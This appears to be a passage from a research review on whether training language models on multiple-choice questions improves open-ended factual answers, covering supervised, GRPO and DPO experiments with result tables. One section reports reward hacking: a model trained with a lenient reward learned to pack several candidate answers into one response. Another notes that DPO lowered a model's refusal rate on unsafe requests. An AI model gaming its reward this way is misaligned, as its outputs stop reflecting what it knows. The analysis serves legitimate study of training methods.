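Grading errors are a smaller concern. Three language models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6) compared each written answer with the reference and voted. In a sample of 200 responses, the automatic grades agreed with the human majority about 95% of the time. Errors at that rate would mostly affect all conditions alike, unless training had changed the style of the answers in a way that made the models more likely to mark them correct.

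The training targets are probably the most important limitation. In the examples that guided the rewriting, the answer is a letter, "True" or "False", or a short phrase, and Liu and colleagues describe no reasoning in the targets. One example asks for the net exports of a small economy, given its income, consumption, government spending, interest rate and a formula for investment. To get the answer, −50, a model has to calculate investment and then subtract. Training on only the answer or its letter gives the model no practice at those steps.

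The score on open questions therefore combines recall and calculation. Including reasoning in the training answers might also change the result. In *On the Robustness of Answer Formats in Medical Reasoning Models* (2025), supervised training on medical answers with worked reasoning generally improved on the starting model in every answer format.

### Access to facts or practice at answering

Apart from duplicates, the test questions were new to the model, so GLM4-9B's 7.6-point gain on open questions must come from better access to stored facts or from a change in how it answers. It might have learned to answer in exam style, with one short, specific phrase and no hedging or list of candidates. A model that used to give rambling answers or decline to answer would score higher after this change, even if it had gained no knowledge.

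The published scores don't distinguish these explanations. They count only correct answers and don't separate wrong answers from refusals, so it isn't clear whether the model made fewer false statements. An easy check would be to show the untrained model a few open questions with short answers in its prompt. If that alone brought it close to 34%, most of the gain would come from practice with the format.

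Access and practice may not be sharply distinct, however. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) found that models that practised a form of request on unrelated facts, even with wrong answers, were later better at retrieving invented facts they had seen only as statements. If the same is true of real facts, practice with open questions is itself a way to improve access, and developers have no reason to dismiss it. It would also explain the control's failure, since a model that practises only with options gets no practice in answering without them. This fits Zhao and colleagues' broader finding that models did best when the test resembled the training.

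### An earlier case for mixing formats

Khashabi, Min and colleagues (2020) studied whether training on one question format can help with others. In *UnifiedQA*, they argued that the boundaries between formats were artificial because the underlying reasoning is the same. They trained T5, a language model with 11 billion parameters, on eight datasets in four formats: copying a phrase from a passage, answering in the model's own words, multiple choice, and yes/no. For comparison, they also trained versions on a single format each. They then ran twelve tests on all the models, using datasets that weren't in the training data. The table shows four of the tests and the average over all twelve.

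| Training format | NewsQA (news articles) | ROPES (applying a passage) | DROP (reasoning over a passage) | BoolQ-CS (yes/no) | Average of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a phrase | 58.7 | 43.4 | 24.6 | 12.8 | 38.1 |
| Own words | 58.0 | 48.1 | 30.7 | 39.9 | 45.8 |
| Multiple choice | 48.5 | 61.0 | 28.9 | 5.7 | 42.3 |
| Yes/no | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 78.6 | 24.2 |
| All four | 58.9 | 67.0 | 32.5 | 80.4 | 60.7 |

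The multiple-choice version wrote answers surprisingly well, and on ROPES it beat both versions trained on written answers. One likely reason is that it had learned to write the words of the correct option ("sugar") rather than its letter, and taking "sugar" from a list of options is fairly similar to taking a phrase from a passage. NewsQA, ROPES and DROP all supply a passage, so answering their questions requires reading rather than recalling facts.

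Yes/no training had the opposite effect. The model could still read, but it scored close to zero on every test that required a phrase, presumably because it kept answering "yes" or "no". Modern chat models are less brittle, but the example shows that a model trained only on judgements can end up writing nothing else.

Training on each format also contributed a lot to the mixed model's high average. When Khashabi and colleagues removed the only yes/no dataset from the mix, the score on that dataset fell from 90.2 to 8.3, while the other scores hardly changed. Removing any one of the multiple-choice datasets changed the score on NarrativeQA, where the model writes answers in its own words, by at most 0.3 points. This gives no sign that the multiple-choice datasets helped the model write answers, but it doesn't rule that out, because the other multiple-choice datasets were still in the mix each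 time.

A follow-up, *Think you have Solved Direct-Answer Question Answering?* (Bhakthavatsalam, Khashabi and colleagues, 2021), offers the best evidence on real exam questions that multiple-choice training can improve open answers. It turned 2,985 school science questions into open ones and fine-tuned UnifiedQA either on the open training questions alone or on those plus the original multiple-choice questions. Adding the multiple-choice questions raised the score crowd workers gave the written answers from 72 to 75, or from 75 to 81 when the prompt included relevant sentences from a science corpus.

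Those gains were smaller when one of the researchers graded answers to a smaller set of questions. Without the corpus, the scores were 78.8 and 78.7, so the benefit disappeared. With the corpus, the benefit was 1.9 points. The extra training also contained more science, because most of the original questions had failed the conversion to open form and appeared only as multiple choice. A model could learn from their content whatever the format. The multiple-choice questions may therefore have helped by giving the model more material to learn from, on top of training that already taught it to write answers.

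### Later results and the role of the target

Work on models that answer questions about images is consistent with the experiment on exam questions. In *MLLM-DataEngine* (2026), multiple-choice training data gave larger gains than direct-answer data on hard multiple-choice benchmarks, while training on direct answers alone gave the best result (58.6%) on GQA, a test with short written answers.

Developers of large models also use multiple-choice data for purposes other than teaching facts. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes about 3.5 million synthetic questions in the style of MMLU, each with relevant knowledge or reasoning written out. Adding a billion tokens of this material to 100 billion tokens of continued training mainly improved mathematical and structured reasoning, while scores on other benchmarks stayed about the same.

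In one supervised experiment, training on questions with options did improve answers to open questions, but only mathematics was tested. Chen, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Cog-DRIFT*, collected problems that a model had failed in all of 64 attempts. They added four options, ten options or a partly masked answer (such as "1_ _" for 101) and had the model try again, reasoning first and then writing out the answer itself rather than a letter. They fine-tuned the model on its successful attempts, then tested it on the original problems without options or hints. It solved 11.1% after training with four options, 15.5% with ten and 18.9% with the masked answer, up from zero.

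This is real transfer between formats, but the test problems were the ones the model had just trained on, so it could have remembered "21" from writing it at the end of a worked solution. That would still be learning an answer, and it might be enough for a developer who wants a model to know a particular question bank. Chen and colleagues report that the models held up fairly well on mathematics problems from outside the training set, with a modest drop for the easier formats, but they don't report an improvement.

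Lucky guesses may help explain the order of the three results. With four options, the model was right 33.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. If it either solved a problem or guessed blindly, about two-thirds of its correct answers were guesses, and the reasoning before them was probably wrong. More options and masked answers make lucky guesses less likely, so fewer faulty solutions get into the training data. They also make the model produce more of the answer itself, as it must on open questions.

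## Training models to reason before they choose: medical questions and reinforcement learning

The exam-question experiment that found no transfer appears to have trained its model on answers without reasoning. Medical researchers have also trained models to write out their reasoning before choosing an option. Some of these models became better at answering new open questions, which is the most favourable evidence so far for multiple-choice training. But another model trained this way became almost unable to answer questions that came without options.

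### Reasoning from a teacher or from trial and error

Taveekitworachai, Pongjirapat and colleagues (2025), in *Single Answer Is Not Enough*, started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open chat model with 7 billion parameters. They had 19,778 multiple-choice questions from medical exams and used a language model to rewrite 14,382 of them as open-ended questions. They then trained separate copies of Qwen on one format or the other, using two methods.

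For supervised training, a larger teacher model tried each question up to 20 times, and the researchers kept only responses that reached the right answer. This left 16,591 multiple-choice examples and 9,416 open ones. The smaller model learned to imitate the teacher's reasoning as well as its answers.

During reinforcement learning, the model had no teacher and wrote eight responses to each question. It earned one reward when a response's final answer matched the key and another when the response marked off its reasoning in the required way.

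The researchers tested the models on four sets of medical exam questions, both with answer options and in open form. GPT-4.1-mini judged the open answers against the reference answers, with instructions to reject any that were vague or covered several possibilities. The table gives average scores in per cent.

| Training | Multiple choice | Open, judged | Open, exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.4 | 43.2 | 7.9 |
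| None, but told to reason first | 31.2 | 43.4 | 8.5 |
| Supervised, multiple choice | 39.6 | 48.0 | 11.1 |
| Supervised, open | 37.7 | 46.6 | 11.3 |
| Reinforcement, multiple choice | 39.3 | 46.3 | 10.0 |
| Reinforcement, open | 36.8 | 25.2 | 1.0 |

The scores for the two formats are not comparable, because many questions couldn't be converted. Only 2,180 of the 6,150 questions in the largest test set have an open version. On the open questions, both kinds of multiple-choice training improved judged accuracy over the starting model, supervised training by 4.8 points and reinforcement learning by 3.1. Telling the starting model to reason first raised its score by only 0.2 points, so the instruction to reason doesn't explain these gains.

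The open tests contain 6,235 questions. By a rough calculation, the 95% margin on a difference between two scores is about 2 points from sampling error alone, so both gains are probably real. The researchers also ran four variations of reinforcement learning on multiple choice, changing the prompt, the reward or the length of training. All four scored higher than the starting model on open questions, at between 44.6% and 46.2%, but the smallest gain was only 1.4 points.

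In January 2026 the researchers revised the paper and retitled it *On the Robustness of Answer Formats in Medical Reasoning Models*. The figures above come from the first version, which concluded that reinforcement learning carried over better between formats. The revised abstract instead concludes that supervised training gives steadier results, while reinforcement learning is often brittle and depends heavily on the design of the reward. It also describes the training data as matched, whereas the supervised sets in the first version differed considerably in size. The first version's results on open questions fit the later conclusion better than the original one.

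### What the open gains could consist of

The multiple-choice column shows how much a model can gain by learning to answer in the right form. Random guessing would score roughly 17% on these tests, since some have up to ten options. The untrained model scored 13.4%, so it must often have failed to give its choice in a form the grading program could read. Telling it to reason first raised the score to 31.2% without teaching it any medicine.

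On open questions, the untrained model had no such obvious difficulty. Still, as in the exam-question experiment, part of the gain could come from a more definite answering style, which this judge's instructions favoured. The rise in exact-match scores doesn't rule this out, because style affects that measure too.

Another possible explanation for the gain from supervised training is that the student learned new medical facts from the explanations of its teacher, a model with 30 billion parameters. A fact from one exam question can help with another. In that case, the options would have had little to do with the gain. Supervised training on open questions, with the same teacher, raised the open score almost as much with far fewer examples. An experiment that taught the same reasoning for the same questions, with and without options in the prompt, would measure what the options contribute.

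The student also learned to reason at length like its teacher, averaging about 1,400 tokens on open questions, compared with 146 for the starting model. The model trained by reinforcement learning averaged only 167, so much longer reasoning can't explain its smaller gain. Facts learned from a teacher can't explain it either. This gain is therefore better evidence than the student's that practice at choosing answers can improve access to stored facts, although a change in answering style could also explain the gain.

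Even training on a teacher's reasoning doesn't always improve answers to open questions. The medical model m1 started from the same Qwen model and learned from reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 wrote for medical multiple-choice questions. It scored 39.3% on multiple choice, almost the same as the supervised model in the table, but 39.0% on open questions, about 4 points below the untrained model. The supervised model and m1 had different teachers, training questions and settings, so we can't tell from this comparison which of these mattered.

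### How the open reward backfired

Reinforcement learning on open questions lowered the score from 43.2% to 25.2%, although it should have been the most direct way to improve open answers. The researchers traced the drop to the training reward, which counted an answer as correct if the reference answer appeared anywhere in it. When the reference answer to a question about the Boardwalk club was "Oasis", a model could earn the reward by writing "Blur, Oasis, Pulp or Suede". The trained model often gave several answers at once like this, and the judge rejected such responses at test time.

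The drop therefore shows that the training reward and the test had different rules. It isn't evidence that the model lost medical knowledge or that open questions make poor training material. A multiple-choice reward avoids this problem because the model has to choose one option.

Better rewards for open answers led to much higher scores. The researchers also trained models to write ranked lists of possible answers to open questions, with another language model checking each item. The trained model scored 30.4% on ordinary open questions when the checker was GPT-4.1-mini and 43.2% when it was Gemini 2.5 Flash. In a separate series of runs, penalising long lists raised the score on open questions from 34.6% to as much as 48.3%. *Med-U1* (2025) also adapts the reward to the task, with different rules for multiple-choice, numerical and open medical answers.

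Multiple choice did not always beat open questions under the faulty reward, either. The next table shows the change, in per cent, in judged accuracy on open questions when reinforcement learning began from different models.

| Starting model | Before | After multiple choice | After open questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 43.2 | 46.3 | 25.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 35.7 | 36.5 | 27.6 |
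| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 47.2 | 46.1 | 45.0 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 31.0 | 40.9 | 39.8 |
| m1 | 39.0 | 41.7 | 45.5 |
| AlphaMed | 9.5 | 18.6 | 38.4 |

Multiple-choice training barely changed or slightly lowered the open-answer scores of the two models in the second and third rows. When told to reason first, the smaller one scored 40.2% without any training, which is higher than its score after training. OpenThinker3, a general reasoning model, gained nearly 10 points from multiple-choice training, but training on open questions helped it almost as much. A developer therefore could not count on getting the main experiment's 3-point gain with another starting model.

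### AlphaMed and the loss of open answers

The last row of the table, which begins with a very low score, comes from *Beyond Distillation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The paper describes AlphaMed, a family of medical models trained only by reinforcement learning on multiple-choice questions. The models were rewarded only for ending a response with the correct letter in a specified format. The training included no examples of reasoning, yet the models began to work through questions in numbered steps. In a pilot study, training on 1,200 questions raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions, by 15.5 points.

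These results come from six sets of multiple-choice medical questions. Taveekitworachai and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter version, based on the same Qwen model as their own, with and without answer options. It scored 40.5% with options and 9.5% without them. The 9.5% was 34 points below its starting model's score on the open questions. Their own model, trained on the same questions with the same kind of reward, scored 46.3%.

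AlphaMed still had much of the knowledge it seemed to have lost. Telling it to reason first raised its open score from 9.5% to 24.5%, and that instruction can't have taught it new facts. Further reinforcement learning on open questions, which could have taught it some, raised the score to 38.4%, although the reward was the same one that had encouraged the starting model to pack its answers. That score is still almost 5 points below the untrained model's.

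Other models can score equally low because they fail to answer in the expected form. HuatuoGPT-o1, a medical model built on the same Qwen model with supervised training, often ignored the required format. It scored 17.8% on multiple choice and 3.8% on open questions. For these models, a low score on open questions is a poor measure of how much medical knowledge they have stored, but someone who asks an open question still gets a bad answer.

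The cause of AlphaMed's collapse remains unclear. Taveekitworachai and colleagues suspected the length of training, because AlphaMed had trained for about twice as many steps as their model. But when they doubled their own training, the open score fell only from 46.3% to 45.1%. They also suspected AlphaMed's lack of a reward for marking off the reasoning, but removing that reward from their own training left the score at 46.2%. They tested the two changes separately, so the combination might still be responsible, as might some other difference in the training set-up.

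AlphaMed's recovery gives some support to training in stages, with multiple choice first and open questions afterwards. Training on open questions brought AlphaMed to 38.4%, but brought the untrained Qwen model to only 25.2%. The researchers suggest that training on a simpler format first made the later stage more stable. However, both scores were lower than the starting model's score before any of this training, so training in stages has so far only reduced the loss.

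Mixing the formats didn't reliably help either. Reinforcement learning on a mixture of multiple-choice and open questions gave 32.0% on open questions, which was better than training on open questions alone but far worse than training on multiple choice alone. A mixture of multiple choice and ranked lists gave 47.9%. In these experiments, the choice of reward seems to matter more than the number of formats.

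### Why four options reward lucky guesses

Both AlphaMed and the models that Taveekitworachai and colleagues trained used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method of reinforcement learning. The model writes a group of responses to the same question, and each response gets a score relative to the others:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

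Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all eight responses are right or all are wrong, they get the same reward and the question contributes nothing to training.

Now suppose that the model has no idea of the answer and picks one of four options at random. The chance that at least one of its eight responses earns a reward is

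1 − (3/4)⁸ ≈ 0.90

so nine out of ten such questions will reinforce at least one response that was right by luck. With ten options, the figure is still 57%. On an open question, the rewards would nearly always all be zero, and the model would learn nothing from it.

The formula also gives rare successes more weight. Each right response has an advantage of 1.73 if two of the eight are right, but 0.58 if six are. A lucky guess on a question the model doesn't understand can therefore get three times the boost of a sound answer to a question it mostly understands.

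Lucky guesses may do less damage than this suggests. If the guess has nothing to do with the reasoning, the same bad reasoning will earn a reward on some questions and miss it on others, and over many questions the effects should roughly cancel out. Shortcuts that beat chance, such as ruling out odd-looking options, are a bigger problem because they earn rewards consistently.

Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, describe both effects in one formula. When the reasoning is wrong, the chance of choosing the correct option anyway is

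(1 − λ) s + λ / n

Here n is the number of options, λ is the share of random guessing, and s is the chance that the model prefers the correct option for some other reason, such as weak distractors. If λ is 0.5 and s is 0.6, faulty reasoning earns the reward 42.5% of the time with four options and 35% with ten. With four options and better distractors that lower s to 0.2, the rate falls to 22.5%, so in this example three good distractors work better than nine weak ones.

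They then measured how often a response had a correct answer but flawed reasoning, using DeepSeek-V3.1 to judge the reasoning and people to verify its judgements. Such responses made up 24.1% of the total with two options and 9.5% with ten. In a separate comparison, improving the distractors cut the share from 26.0% to 11.0%.

### Better distractors or no options at all

According to Guo and colleagues, the developers of the reasoning models Kimi k1.5 and Seed-Thinking-v1.5 avoided the problem by dropping multiple-choice questions or converting them to open-ended ones. Guo and colleagues argue that this throws away useful information, because a well-chosen wrong option exposes a misconception that training can then correct.

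One study tested the effect of distractors by cutting MMLU-Pro questions down to two options. Each question kept either the wrong option that had most often misled the model (a strong distractor) or the one that had least often misled it (a weak one). After training on these questions, Qwen2-7B scored 47.0% on ten-option questions with the strong distractors and 39.9% with the weak ones. With weak distractors, the model quickly learned to get many questions right every time, and its responses became shorter, which suggests that it was reasoning less.

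The distractors that had misled the model itself worked slightly better than those that had misled other models. This fits the idea that a model's own mistakes make the hardest options. Guo and colleagues based a training method on this idea. A language model proposes new wrong options, and a new option replaces the weakest existing one if the model being trained is more likely to choose the new one. The method needs a check that the new options are wrong, because among 5,000 questions, 222 received at least one proposed distractor that meant the same as the correct answer, such as "thiamine" for "vitamin B1".

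Guo and colleagues compared this method with ordinary multiple-choice training and with three ways of making the same medical questions open-ended. The table gives the average accuracy on five tests and the score on one of them, PubMedQA, a set of yes/no questions about biomedical research. They used PubMedQA as a short-answer test, while the other four are multiple-choice.

| Reinforcement learning on | Qwen2-7B, average | Qwen2-7B, PubMedQA | Llama-3.1-8B, average | Llama-3.1-8B, PubMedQA |
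|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (untrained) | 39.4 | 69.5 | 48.6 | 78.0 |
| Original multiple choice | 40.9 | 72.5 | 49.5 | 77.8 |
| Questions without their options | 40.8 | 72.0 | 50.5 | 78.3 |
| The same, unsuitable questions removed | 40.9 | 72.9 | 50.9 | 78.5 |
| Questions rewritten as open ones | 40.4 | 71.2 | 50.5 | 78.8 |
| Multiple choice, better distractors | 42.6 | 74.0 | 51.9 | 77.6 |

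Better distractors clearly helped the models choose the right answer. For short answers, the evidence is mixed. Qwen2 did best after training with the better distractors, but Llama did slightly worse after that training than with none. Even the Qwen2 result is weak evidence of how well a model recalls a diagnosis or a drug name, because a yes/no question leaves very few possible answers.

The table gives more evidence about transfer from open questions to multiple choice. Training on open questions improved average accuracy on tests that were mostly multiple choice, and for Llama it did so more than ordinary multiple-choice training. Similarly, Taveekitworachai and colleagues found that their model trained on open questions reached 36.8% on multiple choice, close to the 39.3% of the model trained on multiple choice. Training on open questions seems to improve multiple-choice performance more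 dependably than the reverse.

One reason may be that models adapt to the exact format of the multiple-choice questions they are trained on. Guo and colleagues trained models on questions with two, four, six, eight or ten options and tested them on each number. Accuracy was generally highest when the training and test numbers matched, and fell as the difference between them grew. They attribute this to overfitting to the number of options. The experiment didn't include open-ended questions, which would be an even larger change from the training format.

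### Majority votes without an answer key

The number of possible answers matters even more when a model trains without an answer key. In one method, the model answers each question several times, and the most common answer serves as the key. Fan, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers*, tested this method on problems from a mathematics competition, once in their original open-ended form and once with four options, using the same model and training procedure. Accuracy rose steadily on the open-ended version, but on the four-option version it rose at first and then collapsed.

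For example, suppose a model makes eight attempts at a question whose correct answer is 21. In the open version, two attempts give 12, one gives 21, and the other five give five different wrong numbers. The majority answer, 12, serves as the key, so two wrong attempts earn a reward and the correct one doesn't. The other five rightly earn nothing, so five of the eight rewards are correct even though the key is wrong.

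With four options, the same mistakes can fall on only three wrong letters. Suppose four attempts choose A, two choose B, one chooses D, and one chooses C, the correct answer. A wins the vote, so four wrong attempts now earn a reward, and only three of the eight rewards are correct. Training on these rewards makes the model choose A more often, so the next vote is even more likely to be wrong.

Fan and colleagues measured this protection as the accuracy of the rewards minus the accuracy of the majority answers. The difference was 0.246 for open questions and 0.001 for multiple choice. A wrong majority answer therefore did much less harm on open questions, where the other wrong answers could vary widely.

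This result shows that the set of possible answers can decide whether self-training works, even when the questions are identical. It doesn't mean that multiple-choice training with a correct key will collapse, because a correct key never rewards a wrong option. The experiment tested each model only in the format it had trained on, so it didn't measure transfer between formats.

On multiple-choice medical questions, majority voting raised the average accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B only modestly, from 63.5% to 67.1% across four sets of questions. Fan and colleagues then replaced the vote with a separate model that scored each step of the reasoning, and used the lowest score as the reward, which raised accuracy to 74.0%. When the reward was the average score instead, many good steps could make up for a bad one. In a test on one set of questions, the average score approached its maximum while accuracy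 fell below that of the untrained model.

*Boosting Process-Correct CoT Reasoning by Modeling Solvability of Multiple-Choice QA* (2025) addresses flawed reasoning differently, by accounting for how solvable each multiple-choice question is for the model. Compared with a standard version of reinforcement learning, this improved both the final answers and the reasoning behind them, and the reasoning improved more. Better reasoning is more likely to help with open questions than getting better at choosing a letter, but the mathematics tests in that study were also multiple-choice, as were all of Fan and colleagues' medical tests.

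### Images and longer writing

Outside medicine, some researchers use multiple choice mainly because it makes the reward easier to compute. *Asking like Socrates* (2025) trained a model to answer questions about satellite and aerial images. With written answers, the reward rose slowly and swung widely during training. When the researchers turned the same task into multiple choice, the reward rose smoothly, and the final model scored 0.4 to 1.6 points higher on three measures. Some of that smoothness is expected, because multiple choice has fewer possible answers. The gains in score are small, and they would count as transfer only on tests without options.

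*Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) applies the idea to writing that has no single correct answer. The model reads two responses to a request, reasons about them and picks the better one, earning a reward if its choice matches the known preference. This training improved the model's own open-ended writing and its ability to follow instructions, so practice at choosing can change what a model writes. But the quality of such writing is visible in the text itself, as it was in the imitations of period prose, while a factual error often isn't.

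## Preference training on pairs of true and false answers

Direct preference optimization (DPO) can train a model to prefer "Oasis" to "Blur" without showing it any options. DPO has sometimes made written answers worse, even though it seems like the most direct way to use exam options to improve them. The outcome depends heavily on where the answer pairs come from.

Pairs come from two main sources. Exam datasets provide right and wrong answers written in advance, but the model may give all of them very little probability. Researchers can also have a model answer each question several times, check the answers and pair a truer one with a less true one. This takes more work because the answers have to be checked, but it trains the model on text it actually writes. Some methods mix the two sources, and others take the labels from the model's own judgments of its answers.

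### How both answers can become less likely

The DPO loss depends only on how much training has raised the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The preferred answer often becomes less likely during training, a side effect that others had noticed before Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) studied it in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They call it *likelihood displacement* and define it as a fall in the average log probability of the preferred answers while the loss also falls. When both answers become less likely, the lost probability goes to other answers.

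A training step that favors Oasis over Blur can make Oasis less likely, because the answers share the network's weights and the step can also raise a third answer. This couldn't happen if every one-word answer had its own independent score. Suppose the step multiplies the probability of Oasis by 4 and that of Pulp by 64 and leaves Blur's unchanged, and the model then rescales all three to add up to 100%.

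| Answer | Before | Multiplied by | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oasis (preferred) | 60% | 4 | 26.4% |
| Blur (rejected) | 30% | 1 | 3.3% |
| Pulp (not in the pair) | 10% | 64 | 70.3% |

After training, Oasis is eight times as likely as Blur, up from twice as likely. With β = 1, this lowers the DPO loss from 0.69 to 0.22, so the training has worked by that measure. But the model now writes Pulp in seven out of ten attempts, whereas before training it wrote Oasis in most of them.

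Razin and colleagues explain how this can happen. A model scores each possible next token by comparing its internal state with a vector that represents the token. Training on a one-word pair moves the internal state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. If the two vectors are similar, most of what they have in common cancels out, and the remainder may point more towards a third word's vector than towards the preferred one. In the example, the vector for Pulp lies three times as far in that direction as the vector for Oasis (4³ = 64).

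They tested this by training models on single prompts that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to as little as 1%, and "Yes" was among the words that gained the most probability. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 99% to 3%, but much of it went to variants such as a lower-case "yes". The researchers call the shift towards the opposite answer catastrophic and the shift towards variants of the same answer benign.

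For longer answers, they derived a score that predicts which pairs cause the problem:

CHES(y⁺, y⁻) = ⟨H⁺, H⁻⟩ − ‖H⁺‖²

H⁺ and H⁻ are the sums of the model's internal states over the tokens of the preferred and rejected answers, and a high score means the model represents the two answers similarly. On general chat data, training on the highest-scoring pairs lowered the probability of the preferred answers the most, while training on the lowest-scoring pairs raised it. The number of characters that differed between the two answers did not predict these changes.

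This could be a problem for exam questions, because a good distractor resembles the right answer. Questions with hard distractors were better for training in Guo and colleagues' reinforcement-learning experiments, but in DPO hard distractors might shift probability to answers outside the pair. The displacement experiments did not use pairs of true and false answers, so this is only a prediction.

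Using a model's own answers doesn't prevent displacement either. In another experiment, Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote two responses to each unsafe request, and DPO trained it to prefer refusals. For more than 70% of the requests, both responses were refusals, which made them very similar. Training lowered the model's refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. Adding a term to the loss that made the model imitate the preferred responses prevented the fall. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity scores raised the refusal rate more than adding the term did.

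### Ranking the right answer first

If preference training works as intended, the model should at least give preferred answers a higher probability than rejected ones. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call the share of pairs where this happens the *ranking accuracy*. This is a stricter test than comparing implicit rewards, which only measure changes since training began. Several well-known chat models, including Llama 2 7B Chat and Zephyr 7B, scored below 60% on common preference datasets.

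The researchers then ran DPO themselves. When a model with 2.8 billion parameters reached its lowest loss on held-out data, it had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that it had ranked wrongly at the start. They prove that a model ranks a pair correctly exactly when

loss ≤ −log σ(βc), where c = log [P₀(y⁻) / P₀(y⁺)]

P₀ is again the starting model, so c measures how strongly that model favoured the wrong answer. Suppose it gave Blur a probability of 5% and Oasis 0.1%. Then c is about 3.9, and with β = 0.1 the loss only has to fall from 0.69 to 0.52. When the answers are paragraphs, small differences add up over hundreds of tokens, so c can be much larger. If c is 50, the loss has to fall to 0.007. The pairs that were hardest to correct were much longer than the easy ones, so DPO may reorder short factual answers more easily than chat responses.

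Models that ranked answers better did not reliably write better ones. The researchers measured writing by win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the model's response to another. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together while the model's weights were close to their starting values. After that, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. This is a practical counterpart to the theorem that a model can learn to rank answers without learning to write them. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) argues that win rate is the only evaluation grounded in what a model generates. For factual questions, the equivalent is to grade the answers a model writes.

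### Exam questions and truthfulness scores

In *GRATH*, an early attempt to use exam questions in this way, Chen, Song and Li (2024) took questions from ARC-Challenge, a school science exam, and had a 7-billion-parameter chat model write a plausible right answer and a plausible wrong answer to each. They trained the model on 1,092 such pairs with DPO, had it rewrite the right answers, and trained it again. For comparison, they also ran DPO on the exam's own answers.

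The table gives two scores from TruthfulQA, a test of misconceptions. MC1 is the share of questions on which the model assigns the right answer a higher probability than any other listed answer. MC2 is the share of the listed answers' total probability that the model assigns to the right answers.

| Training | Llama2-Chat, MC1 | Llama2-Chat, MC2 | Zephyr, MC1 | Zephyr, MC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
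| None | 30.2 | 45.3 | 42.2 | 57.8 |
| DPO on the exam's answers | 36.7 | 52.1 | 38.0 | 55.2 |
| GRATH | 54.7 | 69.1 | 53.9 | 66.7 |

The gains from GRATH are large, but both measures score text that the test supplies, and the researchers did not grade the truthfulness of anything the trained models wrote. Some of the gain may also come from style, since the six examples the model followed when writing its pairs came from TruthfulQA, and examples from another dataset gave lower scores. Some of the "right" answers in the training pairs were false, which the researchers take as a sign that the model learned from the difference between the answers in a pair. Zephyr's MMLU score also fell from 60.7 to 51.4.

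MC1 peaked after three or four rounds of DPO, and at about the same point MC2 became impossible to compute. The researchers suspect that the model by then gave fluent text almost no probability, which left the denominator of MC2 practically zero. Such a model can still rank the right answer first, but it will almost never write that answer.

### Rare facts and the model's own false answers

*PretrainRL* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) did test what models write. It focused on rare facts, which models tend to get wrong by giving a more common answer of the same kind. For each fact, the preferred answer was the true one from a dataset, and the rejected answers were the false ones to which the model gave the highest probability.

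The experiment compared training with DPO alone, with plain imitation of the true statements, and with a weighted sum of the two losses. All the models were base models, which had been pretrained but not trained for chat. The table shows their percentage accuracy on PopQA, a question set that includes many obscure facts, and on a second set drawn from the Wikidata database.

| Training | PopQA: Qwen3-4B | PopQA: Qwen3-8B | PopQA: Llama3-8B | Wikidata: Qwen3-4B | Wikidata: Qwen3-8B | Wikidata: Llama3-8B |
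|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.1 | 16.3 | 23.7 | 20.7 | 24.0 | 27.6 |
| DPO alone | 9.7 | 13.1 | 15.7 | 33.8 | 38.5 | 54.4 |
| Imitation alone | 30.0 | 38.5 | 13.4 | 37.4 | 31.5 | 53.2 |
| Both | 37.7 | 48.6 | 50.2 | 46.2 | 47.6 | 64.7 |

DPO alone made all three models worse on PopQA and better on Wikidata. Liu and colleagues explain that when the true answer starts with a very low probability, DPO tends to lower the false answer's probability instead of raising the true one's. They also measured how often the true answer appeared on a short list of the model's most likely answers, and the results support this explanation. For Qwen3-4B, DPO cut this from 31.6% of questions to 18.1% on PopQA and from 67.0% to 47.5% on Wikidata, even though accuracy on Wikidata rose. DPO seems to have moved some true answers into first place while pushing others off the list.

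An imitation term directly raises the probability of the true answer, whatever happens to the probability of the false one. Combining it with the DPO loss gave the best accuracy in every column, which is the clearest evidence in these experiments that DPO needs such a term to improve written facts. But imitation alone made Llama3-8B much worse on PopQA, for no obvious reason, and chat versions of the models improved less than base versions. Some of the gains may also come from newly learned facts, because training a model to imitate true statements can teach it those facts.

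### Biographies and medical answers

By 2023, preference training had already improved longer texts about people and topics outside the training data. For *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) collected ten short biographies of each of 355 people and six answers to each of six questions about 200 medical conditions. They scored every text either with FActScore, using Wikipedia as the source, or with a method that needed no reference. In that method, they turned each claim in the text into a question, sampled 20 answers from a model and used the share that agreed with the most common answer as a measure of confidence.

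For each prompt, the researchers paired every text with every other and marked the higher-scoring one as preferred. They first trained the models to imitate the texts, then trained them on the pairs with DPO. The table gives the average number of correct and wrong claims per text, and the error rate, for people and conditions not in the training data.

| Model and training | Biographies: correct | Wrong | Error rate | Medical: correct | Wrong | Error rate |
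|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1, imitation only | 13.8 | 12.2 | 43.2% | 10.8 | 6.3 | 37.0% |
| Llama-1, Wikipedia pairs | 14.8 | 3.8 | 18.8% | 10.9 | 4.5 | 29.3% |
| Llama-1, confidence pairs | 10.6 | 2.9 | 21.7% | 12.3 | 6.9 | 35.8% |
| Llama-2, imitation only | 12.2 | 5.2 | 29.9% | 11.8 | 6.8 | 36.5% |
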